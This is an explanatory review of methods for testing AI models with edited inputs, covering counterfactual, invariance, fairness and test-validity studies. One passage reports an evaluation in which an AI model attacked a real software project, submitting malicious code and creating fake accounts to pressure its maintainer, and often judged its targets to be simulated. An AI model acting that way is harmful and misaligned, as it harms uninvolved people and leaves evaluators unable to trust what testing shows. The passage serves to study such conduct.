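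Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Humans scored 98.9% and 97.5%. About 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures gave the familiar number. Results were similar when the models had to complete a sentence with a number of their own instead of choosing from four options, which might have steered them toward the familiar number. Accuracy was then 46.8%, and about 74% of the errors still gave the familiar number.

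The human figures look better than they should because each is the majority vote of 25 people per picture. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. So the 97.5% figure does not show how often a single person glancing at a picture would be right. The comparison still shows that the altered pictures are readable, which is enough to rule out bad images as the main cause.

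Some of the errors still come from difficulty with counting. On altered pictures, the models were 69% accurate when the correct number was two and 20% accurate when it was seven or more. They also gave the familiar number more often when the edit removed something, such as one leg of four (about two thirds of cases), than when it added something (22% to 36%). A tester who only adds parts would underestimate the problem.

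On an ordinary picture, a model gives the same answer whether it counts or relies on memory. High accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict high accuracy on altered ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma 4 31B, which has downloadable weights, had the best score on altered pictures, 64.6%.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several remedies, none of which helped much:

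| Change | Models tested | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Letting the model reason before it answers | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Raising the model's internal attention to those parts | 14 | 3.3 points |

Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word such as "animal" made almost no difference, so the habit seems to start when the model recognises the subject in the picture.

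The main results come from models with reasoning switched off, including the two closed models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The trial with reasoning covered only two families of open models, and stronger models have come out since. The study shows that the weakness was still common in models released in 2026, but not how large it is in the best systems running at full effort.

The rise from 17% in one study to 49.5% in the other does not show progress either, because Vo and colleagues included game boards and patterned grids with many more things to count, and no model appears in both main comparisons.

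### Replacing familiar names with invented ones

A tester can remove everything familiar from a text and keep the task the same. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about the introduction of each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They then produced ten fictional versions of each text, with new names, dates and numbers. An article about the Apollo programme becomes one about an invented programme with invented astronauts. To keep each version coherent, events must stay in the same order and related numbers must still add up. For example, if a text reports 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers of injured and dead must sum to the new total.

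All nine models did worse on the fictional versions when a question needed reasoning and its answer changed with the names and numbers. The drops ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Over all questions, the accuracy of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

Strange wording seems to explain only part of the drop on fictional text. Some questions in the test have answers that stay the same when all the names and numbers change. If fictional text were just harder to read, the models should do worse on these questions too. On the ones that needed reasoning, only three of the nine models did worse by a statistically significant amount. The check is imperfect because these questions differ from the ones whose answers change.

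Unlike in the picture studies, few of the models' wrong answers to the reasoning questions matched the answer from the real article (1.0% to 3.2%). The models weren't repeating facts about Apollo when they read about its fictional counterpart. Familiarity helped them less directly, perhaps by letting them confirm a conclusion they had partly worked out, but Tighidet and colleagues don't settle on a mechanism.

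The contrast probably arises because a dog with five legs is still plainly a dog, while a fully fictional article contains little to trigger a memory. Results on partly fictional articles fit this explanation, since accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. The hardest texts seem to be those familiar enough to trigger a memorised fact that they then contradict. To check whether a model is answering from memory, a tester should therefore change one detail and leave the rest recognisable.

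More reasoning did not close the gap between real and fictional articles for GPT-OSS-20B. The gap was 3.1 percentage points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at both medium and high effort, but this change was not statistically significant.

### One changed word in a programming task

An edit can also reverse an instruction. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) changed single words, such as "max" to "min", in 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Six models from mid-2025 then wrote code for the edited problems. The paper reports that the models reacted to the change in only 54% of their answers, but the scoring makes this figure hard to interpret.

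Ismailov and Asanova ran the models' code against the tests for the *original* problem. They took a pass to mean that the model had ignored the edit and counted any failure as a reaction, even if an ordinary bug caused it. The models failed 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit. If models that ignore the edit fail at the same rate, and every genuine reaction produces code that fails the original tests, a measured reaction rate of 54% corresponds to a true rate of about 46% to 50%.

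Other features of the design bias the figure in the opposite direction. A language model chose the replacement words, and Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some edited problems may still have been compatible with the old tests. A correct solution to such a problem would count as a failure to react. The edits were also cumulative, up to ten per problem, so the 54% figure averages lightly and heavily edited versions rather than measuring the response to one flipped word. By the tenth edit, most of the models without extended reasoning passed the old tests less than 30% of the time.

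The name of the function that the model had to write could also contradict the edited description. If the description asks for the shortest word but the function is still called `longestWord`, a sensible programmer might suspect a typo in the description. When the researchers replaced such names with a neutral one, the share of code that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. Part of the models' apparent failure to notice the edit was therefore a reasonable response to contradictory instructions.

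Another condition replaced ordinary words with technical ones, and 56% of the solutions still passed the old tests. Ismailov and Asanova treat this as a sign that models have trouble judging which words matter. Their main example asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When they changed "characters" to "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" or "morphemes", every model still split the text at the spaces. But the number of runs between spaces is the same whatever the units in them are called. The old code is therefore a reasonable answer to the new question, and this example is not evidence of a failure.

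The study's best evidence of recall comes from deleting text. With most of the problem description deleted, the models still passed about 85% of the time when the function name was kept, and 65% when it was replaced with a neutral one. They evidently recognised many of the problems from fragments. A convincing test of the flipped words would need new correct answers for every edited problem, to check whether the code solves the new task and not merely whether it fails the old one.

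### An agent told that its target was real

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity evaluation. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran the evaluation, reported that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted. The Institute later replayed the scenario in simulation and varied what the model was told. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the evaluation.

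That statement should have changed what the model did, but it didn't. The model may have overlooked the statement, disbelieved it, or accepted it and attacked anyway. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by also asking the model directly about the people it was targeting. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, so overlooking the statement can't explain all of the attacks. The model also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. Models from other providers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

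The targets in the replays really were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, because the model had reasoned the same way during the original incident, when the target was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real targets.

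An agent can correctly report that an edit matters and then act as if it did not, so the test has to record the agent's actions as well as its answers in both versions of the scenario.

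## Does the model ignore an edit that should not matter?

An invariance test checks that the model's answer stays the same after an edit that should not matter, whereas the tests in the previous section required the answer to change. Changing the address on the loan application was an invariance test, and the model failed it because its decision changed from refusal to approval.

### Three kinds of test

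*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a procedure for testing language software that relies partly on edits that should not matter. Testers list the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and write up to three kinds of test for each. A *minimum functionality test* is a batch of simple examples with known answers. For instance, "The food is not poor" should not count as a negative review. An *invariance test* changes something irrelevant, such as the city in a tweet to an airline, and checks that the answer stays the same. A *directional expectation test* makes an edit with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the model rate it as more positive.

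Invariance and directional tests check metamorphic relations, like the steering-angle rule, so they work on unlabelled text. Whether an edit is irrelevant depends on the task. When a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, changing a name in both should not change the answer, but changing it in only one should turn duplicates into different questions.

In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether swapping one place name for another in a tweet changed how three commercial services rated its sentiment. They counted a failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Microsoft's service failed on 7.0% of tweets, Google's on 20.8% and Amazon's on 14.8%. In one of the simplest tests, all three failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Those versions of the services are long out of date, but the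 method seems to help testers. In a two-hour trial with 18 people, those given a list of abilities to test and some templates found an average of 6.2 bugs they considered worth investigating, against 2.2 for those given neither.

A model that gives the same answer to every input passes every invariance test, so a pass means little unless the model also does well on the other two kinds of test.

### A definition, and two reviews

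Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put the requirement into mathematical form. Let X be the input, f the model and Z the thing that should not matter. X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed. The model is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if, for all values z and z′,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

The loan model fails for Z = district, because the same applicant scores 18 at one address and 21 at another.

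An address is easy to change, but rewriting a product review so that only its sentiment differs is much harder, and in cases like that X(z′) is not available. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what an invariant model's predictions should look like in ordinary data that record Z. These predictions should look different depending on whether the label causes the text or vice versa.

Suppose a model predicts the star rating of a film review and should ignore the film's genre. The reviewer forms an opinion first, and that opinion shapes the text. If 80% of romance reviews are positive but only 50% of horror reviews are, and an invariant model recognises 90% of positive reviews and mistakes 10% of negative ones for positive in both genres, it will call 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of romance reviews positive, and 50% of horror reviews. This gap isn't a sign of a fault, because it comes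 from the different shares of positive reviews in the two genres. The rates should match across genres *within* each true rating, as they do here, where the model calls 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative reviews positive in both genres.

Suppose instead that a model predicts whether shoppers will vote a review helpful, and that it should ignore whether the review is positive. Shoppers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. In this example, every book review is positive, every shoe review is negative, and half of each are detailed. Book buyers vote every review helpful, while shoe buyers vote only the detailed ones helpful. A model that predicts "helpful" only for detailed reviews ignores sentiment. It predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so this time the *overall* rates match. Among reviews that shoppers did vote helpful, however,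 it predicts "helpful" for all the negative ones and only half of the positive ones. A tester who applied the film criterion would therefore wrongly conclude that the model depends on sentiment.

The shoe result holds when a common cause, here the type of product, links sentiment and votes. If the link instead comes from selection, meaning how examples got into the dataset, the film criterion applies to the shoe problem too, provided the link is *purely spurious*. This means that once Z is known, the part of the text that Z does not affect contains everything the text can reveal about the label.

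Fairness researchers call equal overall rates *demographic parity* and equal rates within each true label *equalised odds*. The two usually conflict, and under the theorem, the choice between them depends on how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether that choice is also ethically right.

A model can show the expected pattern without being invariant, because the pattern describes groups and invariance is defined for each input. If a change of address turns ten approvals into refusals and ten refusals into approvals, the totals stay the same even though 20 applicants get a different decision. The pattern can also mislead if some values of Z never occur in the data, or if the tester has overlooked a common cause. Paired edits reveal changes that cancel out in the totals, but only for the edits that somebody makes.

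### When invariance helps after the data shift

Models learn shortcuts because shortcuts improve accuracy on the training data. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) derive the size of the effect in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* for cases where the label shapes the text, as with the film reviews. Suppose women wrote 40% of the professors' biographies in the training data and 80% of the nurses'. A model that fits these data perfectly multiplies the odds of "professor" by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a woman and by 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a man. Changing "he" to "she" therefore cuts the odds to a sixth. This shortcut helps as long as the proportions hold but does harm when they change.

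Veitch and colleagues prove when invariance protects against such a change. They assume that only the non-causal link between Z and the label shifts, while the causal relationships and the overall share of each label stay the same. If the label causes the text, the invariant model with the lowest expected error on the training data is also the best invariant model on the new data. If the text causes the label, the proof also requires the link to be purely spurious and to come either from selection alone or from a common cause whose effect adds to that of the text. The example of the book and shoe buyers fails this last condition, because detail matters to one group and not to the other.

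The best invariant model may not be the best model overall. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more useful reviews. A model that has to ignore sentiment must then also ignore the part of the detail that came from enthusiasm, even if that part would have been informative in every setting.

In experiments on Amazon reviews, Veitch and colleagues penalised models during training for departing from the expected pattern. When the link between sentiment and the label reversed in the test data, the accuracy of ordinary models fell steeply, in one case to below chance. Models trained with the right penalty lost less accuracy, though they were slightly less accurate on data like the training set. On one dataset, the wrong penalty made the model *more* sensitive to swapped adjectives.

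### Typos, spaces and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) edits questions from eight standard benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The edits add typos and stray spaces, pad questions with quotation marks or blank lines, insert extra context such as a persona, or paraphrase the question. The table gives the percentage-point drop in accuracy under the worst edit of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

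| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline figure of about 21% is the small Llama model's loss from padding. Both commercial models were capable systems, though newer ones have since replaced them, and they lost about as much from typos and spacing as the open models did. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy but reduced its average drop only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

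The table makes models look worse than they would in everyday use, for two reasons. First, each cell reports the most harmful of several changes, and the lowest of several scores would fall below the original even if the changes only added noise. Second, a changed question can be harder to read even if its answer is the same. In human and automated checks, 99.8% of the changed questions kept all the crucial information, but split and missing words may slow people down too.

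A single type of change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes any change of order, even swaps between two models with nearly equal scores.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Then

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

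The first part is large if the model always gets some questions right and others wrong, and the second is large if it gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. Suppose a model gets one question right in every version and a second question right in half of them. Its accuracy is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The within-question variances are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125, or two thirds of the total. A model that got three of four questions right in every version and the fourth wrong in every version would have the same accuracy, but its within-question share would be zero.

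That share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and could not separate changes caused by the wording from changes that would have happened anyway.

### The changes that would have happened anyway

The same problem is more serious when a test is supposed to reveal bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. Each model answered every question once as written and six more times with an added opening sentence that described the patient as a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The answer differed from the one given to the original question in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

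The results do not establish that race and sex changed a fifth of the answers. The models ran at a setting that makes answers vary at random, and although the team ran each original question ten times, the paper does not report how often those runs disagreed. The added sentence also gave a default age of 45 in some cases and could contradict the question. One edited question contained both "45-year-old white male" and "a 25-year-old woman". The six models' separate rates average 36%, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled rate of 20.3%, since every model had the same number of comparisons.

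The missing control, running the same form twice without an edit, is easy to add. Suppose a model's answer changes on 8% of forms when a tester does this, and on 10% when the second copy has a different name. Only about two percentage points are then due to the edit. With 1,000 pairs in each comparison, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the edit may have had no effect.

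Effect sizes need the same correction. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one field, such as gender, in the profiles of 100 survey respondents played by a language model. Repeat runs showed that an edit with no effect would still have produced an average standardised effect of about 0.09, because random differences are rarely exactly zero.

The effect of an edit needs to be compared with that of a paraphrase, because rerunning the model does not control for its reaction to wording in general. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They also re-examined an earlier study of medical advice that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's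 effect exceeded the variation between reruns, but in 12 of those 14 it was no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase has to match the edit in size, since on some questions the rate of changed answers more than doubled as the share of altered words rose from 5% to 60%.

This standard is demanding, and failing to meet it does not show that gender had no effect. The re-examined study had only 100 cases, and some paraphrases of a medical case may change its meaning.

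Counting changed answers can also miss a real bias. Suppose a model approves an applicant in 50% of runs, and in 90% of runs after the applicant's name is changed. Two runs on the original application disagree half the time. A run on the original and a run on the edited version also disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), so the difference between the two rates is zero. To detect the bias, the tester has to look at the direction of the changes or at the model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues did both with biographies of professors and nurses. Swapping gender changed Qwen3-32B's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but making the subject a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which reduces the odds by about 40%.

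### A triage test with a hidden control

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on emergency triage, where nurses rate patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It used 9,346 pairs of cases built from real hospital records, with invented names. The two versions in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The models gave different ratings to between 9.9% and 43.8% of pairs. Young and Matthews treated any rate above 5% as more than chance. The one direct rerun check supports this, since Gemini-3-Flash gave a different rating on only 2 of 499 cases when it was run on them again.

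The other four models had no such check, but one condition in the study comes close to one. Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions to see whether this would reduce bias. The two versions should then be identical, so any remaining difference in a model's output is variation between runs.

| Model | Ratings changed by the swap | Changed with name, age and gender removed | Woman rated less urgent, per man rated less urgent (swap) |
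|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

On this reading, Nemotron's 43.8%, the most alarming figure in the study, is mostly or entirely due to instability. The comparison is rough, because a model's ratings may vary more when a case gives no age. DeepSeek changed its rating about as often on identical text as after the swap, but the changes after the swap were lopsided. It rated the woman's version less urgent in about 770 pairs and the man's in about 360, a net difference of more than 4% of all pairs. With the identifying details removed, the ratio between those two counts was 1.00.

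A control also has to run on the same system as the test. Young and Matthews tested Gemini with only the gender swapped, with only the name swapped, and with both removed. Each edit changed 18% to 19% of ratings, more than the 11.7% for the full swap. But these three versions ran through a different provider from the originals, and such similar results from three different edits suggest that the change of provider caused much of the change in ratings.

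### What a changed name changes

A tester can show a model the same patient as a man and as a woman, a comparison nobody can make with a real patient. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* argues that if the two diagnoses differ, the demographic edit caused the difference, although the design cannot show why. If the model's output varies between runs, this holds only when the diagnoses differ more often than they do on reruns of the same input. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defends similar experiments on people, such as putting random names on job applications. It argues that the names change one aspect of race, how employers perceive the applicant, even though they don't change anyone's race.

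The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to changing a trait while holding everything else equal. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) describes her argument that race and sex are social categories that influence much of the rest of a person's record, so changing one of them should also change whatever it has shaped.

The loan model gives a woman with an income of 36 and a debt of 10 a score of 16, and refuses her. Changing "female" to "male" leaves the score at 16, so the model passes the test. But if employers pay women in her job 10% less than men for the same work, then as a man she would have earned 40, scored 20 and got the loan.

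Both results are correct. The plain swap tests whether the model reacts to a word on the form, and the adjusted one tests whether its decisions pass on an inequality that began elsewhere. A bank needs the plain swap to find out whether its software treats the word "female" as a reason to refuse a loan, but a pass does not show that women and men have the same chance of getting one. The adjusted swap is harder to carry out because it needs a theory of everything that sex has influenced in the applicant's life. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) notes that if race is inseparable from its history, it is unclear how to interpret *any* counterfactual about it. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes avoiding this problem with "backtracking" counterfactuals, which trace a difference back to different starting circumstances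 and so do not assume that a social category can be changed in isolation.

A first name can suggest class, age and region as well as race and sex, and any of these could cause a changed decision. Testers can reduce the ambiguity by using many names, matching them for class, and comparing swaps between groups with swaps within one group. Young and Matthews made this comparison. When they swapped names within a group, such as replacing Keisha with Aaliyah, DeepSeek changed 9.9% of its ratings, in no consistent direction. Changing the gender but keeping the name gave a ratio of 1.57 to the woman's disadvantage, and changing both gave the 2.15 in the table. The patient's stated gender therefore had an effect of its own, which a matching name strengthened.

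### When the answer should change

A 30-year-old woman with sudden abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, which a man with the same symptom cannot have. A model that gave both the same advice would pass an invariance test but endanger the woman. Young and Matthews therefore excluded obstetric cases and did not pair 22 others, such as those with ovarian or prostate complaints. More generally, Yang and colleagues note that their method measures whether a model is sensitive to a trait, not whether it should be.

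An edit is difficult to judge when the trait it changes affects the probability of an answer but doesn't determine it. DeepSeek rated the male and female versions of a chest-pain case differently in 101 pairs, and it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 of them. Heart attacks are less common in women than in men of the same age, so some difference might be defensible. But women who do have heart attacks already wait longer for assessment, and a model that learned from hospital practice could have learned to reproduce that delay. The paired test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody established which of the two ratings was right.

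Testers can avoid arguing about this afterwards if clinicians decide, before the model runs, which cases call for the same answer (an invariance test) and which call for a different one (a directional test). Hiding the details from the model instead is risky. When Young and Matthews removed name, gender and age together, agreement with the nurses' ratings fell for all five models, possibly because age is a legitimate part of judging how urgent a case is.

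## How do testers know that a made-up test case is valid?

An invented or edited test case is valid if the input belongs to the task, the expected answer is right, and any edit changed only what the tester meant to change. Otherwise, the result can mislead. For example, if a tester checking for bias removes a patient's age along with the name, the case's true urgency may change, and a change in the model's urgency rating would then not be evidence of bias.

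A program might alter a handwritten 5 until a classifier no longer labels it 5, then report an error by the classifier. That report is a false alarm if the picture has become an illegible smear, which has no correct label, or a clear 6 that the classifier correctly labels 6. The program can also wrongly record a pass when the picture has become a 6 and the classifier still labels it 5. A smear labeled 5 counts as a pass too, although it provides no evidence that the classifier works.

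An unintended change to a test case can hide a model's district bonus or make a model without one fail. In the loan example, moving an applicant into district A raised the score from 18 to 21 and exposed the bonus. If a careless edit also raises the debt from 10 to 11, the score is only 19, so the model refuses both versions and passes the test. If the edit instead lowers the debt to 9, the score rises from 18 to 20 even in a model with no district bonus, and that model fails.

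Faulty test cases are more common among the errors a search reports than among all the cases it tests. Suppose a classifier is 98% accurate and is tested on 1,000 edited pictures. For 3% of them, the edit changed the correct answer, but the test still uses the old one. The classifier makes about 19 real errors on the 970 valid pictures. It also classifies about 29 of the 30 faulty ones correctly, but the test counts these as errors because they don't match the old answers. About 60% of the reported errors are therefore false.

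### What people saw in generated images

The most direct check is to ask people what a picture shows. Riccio and Tonella (2022) did this for five generators in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input need not be realistic, since a heavily edited picture of a dog can look unreal and still be recognisable as a dog. It also need not preserve the label, which means keeping the correct answer of the original input.

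Each generator produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, all starting from a 5. All except DeepJanus, which can't handle photographs, also produced 20 photographs starting from pizza. The classifier under test no longer gave the starting label to any of these pictures. Two people from a group of 220 then judged each picture, and Riccio and Tonella discarded those on which the two disagreed about validity. In the table, the first figure is the share of pictures that were valid, and the second is the share of those that kept their label.

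| Generator | What it alters | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels (patches, lighting) | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels (faint noise) | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | Latent vector of a generative model | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
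| DeepJanus | Curves that describe the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

On average, only about 38% of the valid house-number pictures kept their label. The two judges agreed on 74 of Sinvad's house numbers and accepted 67 as valid, but only about six still showed a 5. Most of the rest were good pictures of some other digit, so most of the errors Sinvad reported were not errors.

DLFuzz's 50% figure is odd, because its noise is meant to be barely visible. House-number pictures are small and blurred, and some may have been hard to read even before DLFuzz altered them. Apart from an easy attention check, the surveys contained only generated pictures, so they can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the original picture quality. The study also covers only one starting class per task and only 20 photographs per generator.

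### Automatic validators

Checking thousands of pictures by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs to do it. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both rebuild each picture with a network trained on the classifier's own training data and reject the picture if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

In a four-pixel example, black is 0, white is 1, and all training pictures have a black background. The network rebuilds (0, 0, 1, 1) as (0, 0.1, 0.9, 1), and the squared differences add up to 0.02. If someone lightens the background to dark grey, the picture becomes (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1). Because the network has only produced black backgrounds, it might return the same four numbers as before. The error would then be 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.14. With a threshold of 0.05, the validator would reject the picture even though people could still read it.

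The two programs set the threshold differently. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training pictures and sets the threshold to cut off the extreme end, which in this study was the worst 0.01%. DAIV needs a second collection of pictures from outside the task, such as clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates the two collections.

Averaged over generators, tasks and both programs, the validators accepted 84% of the pictures and agreed with people 78% of the time. People accepted about 88% of the pictures on the same kind of average, so a program that accepted every picture would have agreed with them more often than the validators did. Riccio and Tonella nevertheless call the validators' agreement with people a good match.

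The validators were poor at detecting invalid pictures. Excluding DeepJanus's house numbers, people rejected 65 pictures, of which DAIV caught ten and SelfOracle none. Both validators accepted all 18 of the DeepXplore digits that people rejected. DeepXplore's lighting change had turned some digits almost entirely black or white, and the validators perhaps accepted them because a nearly blank picture is easy to rebuild. They also accepted all the photographs, including incoherent patchworks. A network trained on such varied pictures learns enough small features to rebuild nearly anything.

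The validators also rejected valid images. Of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people could read, SelfOracle rejected 60 and DAIV rejected 65, mostly because the background was no longer pure black. People accepted 61% of the house numbers that DeepJanus drew as black-and-white outlines, while the validators accepted at most 1%.

This fault is hard to remove because reconstruction error measures distance from the training data, and testers use the same score to find rare inputs. A filter built on it will reject a legible digit on an unusual background, which is the kind of input edge-case testers are looking for. The filter also doesn't check the label. Both validators accepted every one of Sinvad's house numbers.

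Another common check is whether the new picture is similar to the original, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of one family of generators. This check also can't guarantee that the original label is still correct, because a few strokes can turn a 5 into a 6.

### Newer image generators

Better generators make more convincing pictures, but the pictures don't always match their intended labels. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of generative model using the same search, with 364 people judging the results. It doesn't use automatic validators because they don't check labels. The newest kind, the diffusion model, makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Judges found 92% to 94% of its teddy bear pictures valid, but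 only 49% to 56% of the valid ones still counted as teddy bears. For pizzas, the second figure was 86% to 93%. When the diffusion model made larger changes to pictures of house numbers, it produced 95 apparent errors. Both judges accepted 22 of those pictures as house numbers, and four kept the original digit.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that steers a diffusion model more precisely. In trials on ten everyday classes, HyNeA changed every image classifier's answer every time. Viewers judged that 79% of its pictures still showed the original class, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for an earlier diffusion tool, though the 46% is based on only four pictures. HyNeA is clearly better than Mimicry, but roughly a fifth of its reported errors may still be false.

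In the same study, when HyNeA was used to change a face classifier's answer about one attribute, such as glasses, about 11% of the classifier's other 39 answers also changed, or roughly four per picture. Some of these could be the classifier's mistakes rather than real changes to the faces, since nobody checked the faces by eye. The two rival tools changed fewer of the other answers, but they changed the intended answer in only 47% and 1% of cases.

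Altering a picture of a street scene can accidentally remove the object being tested. If a pedestrian vanishes, a driving system is right not to brake, but the test records a dangerous error. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a method that alters test pictures using language models and diffusion models. The method kept the label in 299 of 300 pictures that each showed one labelled object. In driving scenes, viewers found that the road remained in 98.9% of cases and pedestrians in 84.6% (11 of 13). With so few pedestrian cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 98%.

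### Edits written by language models

Language models can write edits by the thousand, and their mistakes are of a different kind. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open models edit texts in six languages so that a classifier would change its answer. They found four recurring faults:

- The model returned the text unchanged, in 6.7% of cases on a task of sorting sentences by topic and 2.1% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.
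- It added a "not" and left everything else alone, which often failed to change the category.
- It contradicted itself, for example by stating both that something happened and that it was forbidden.
- It answered in the wrong language, usually English.

Unchanged copies of the original are the most obviously harmful test cases. If the test expects a new answer, a model that correctly repeats its old one is marked wrong. When 6.7% of the test cases are copies, even a perfect model would score only 93.3%.

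Circularity is a less visible problem. Wang and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it changed the classifier's answer. That is reasonable for explaining a classifier, which was their aim, but in a test it means that the output of the model being tested determines which edits count as real. On the topic task, directly written edits changed the classifier's answer in 73% to 92% of cases, but often without changing the true topic. If a tester keeps only the edits that change the answer, the test set can never reveal that the model fails to respond to a real change.

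Some teams have people audit a sample of the test cases. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which training rewards correct answers. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to replace a rule in each problem with a false one, such as doing subtraction before multiplication, and to write the new solution. Three doctoral students audited 50 of these problems and found 93.34% unambiguous and 94.67% solvable.

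Those percentages match 140 and 142 out of 150 judgements, three per problem. The ten objections about ambiguity could concern four to ten problems, or 8% to 20% of the sample. Even so, faulty wording can't explain most of the result, because the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones.

The audit criteria don't cover whether Gemini's answers were correct, and the published examples give some reason to doubt them. One problem redefines speed as time divided by distance but gives the answer as 1/60 km/h, when the unit should be hours per kilometre. Another redefines the number of divisors so that 12 has five. The tested model answered six, which is the ordinary count (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12). The model ignored the stated rule, but the question contradicts itself.

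### Edits that are too small or make no sense

These problems also arise in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. The paper identifies several pitfalls in how earlier work produced such questions. Some edits change too little, because altering a single feature can't show how features act together, for example whether a model treats overtime as a reason to resign only when pay is low. Other edits are irrelevant or incoherent, such as a random word inserted before a verb. Others change the original so much that the answer depends on facts the explanation doesn't cover.

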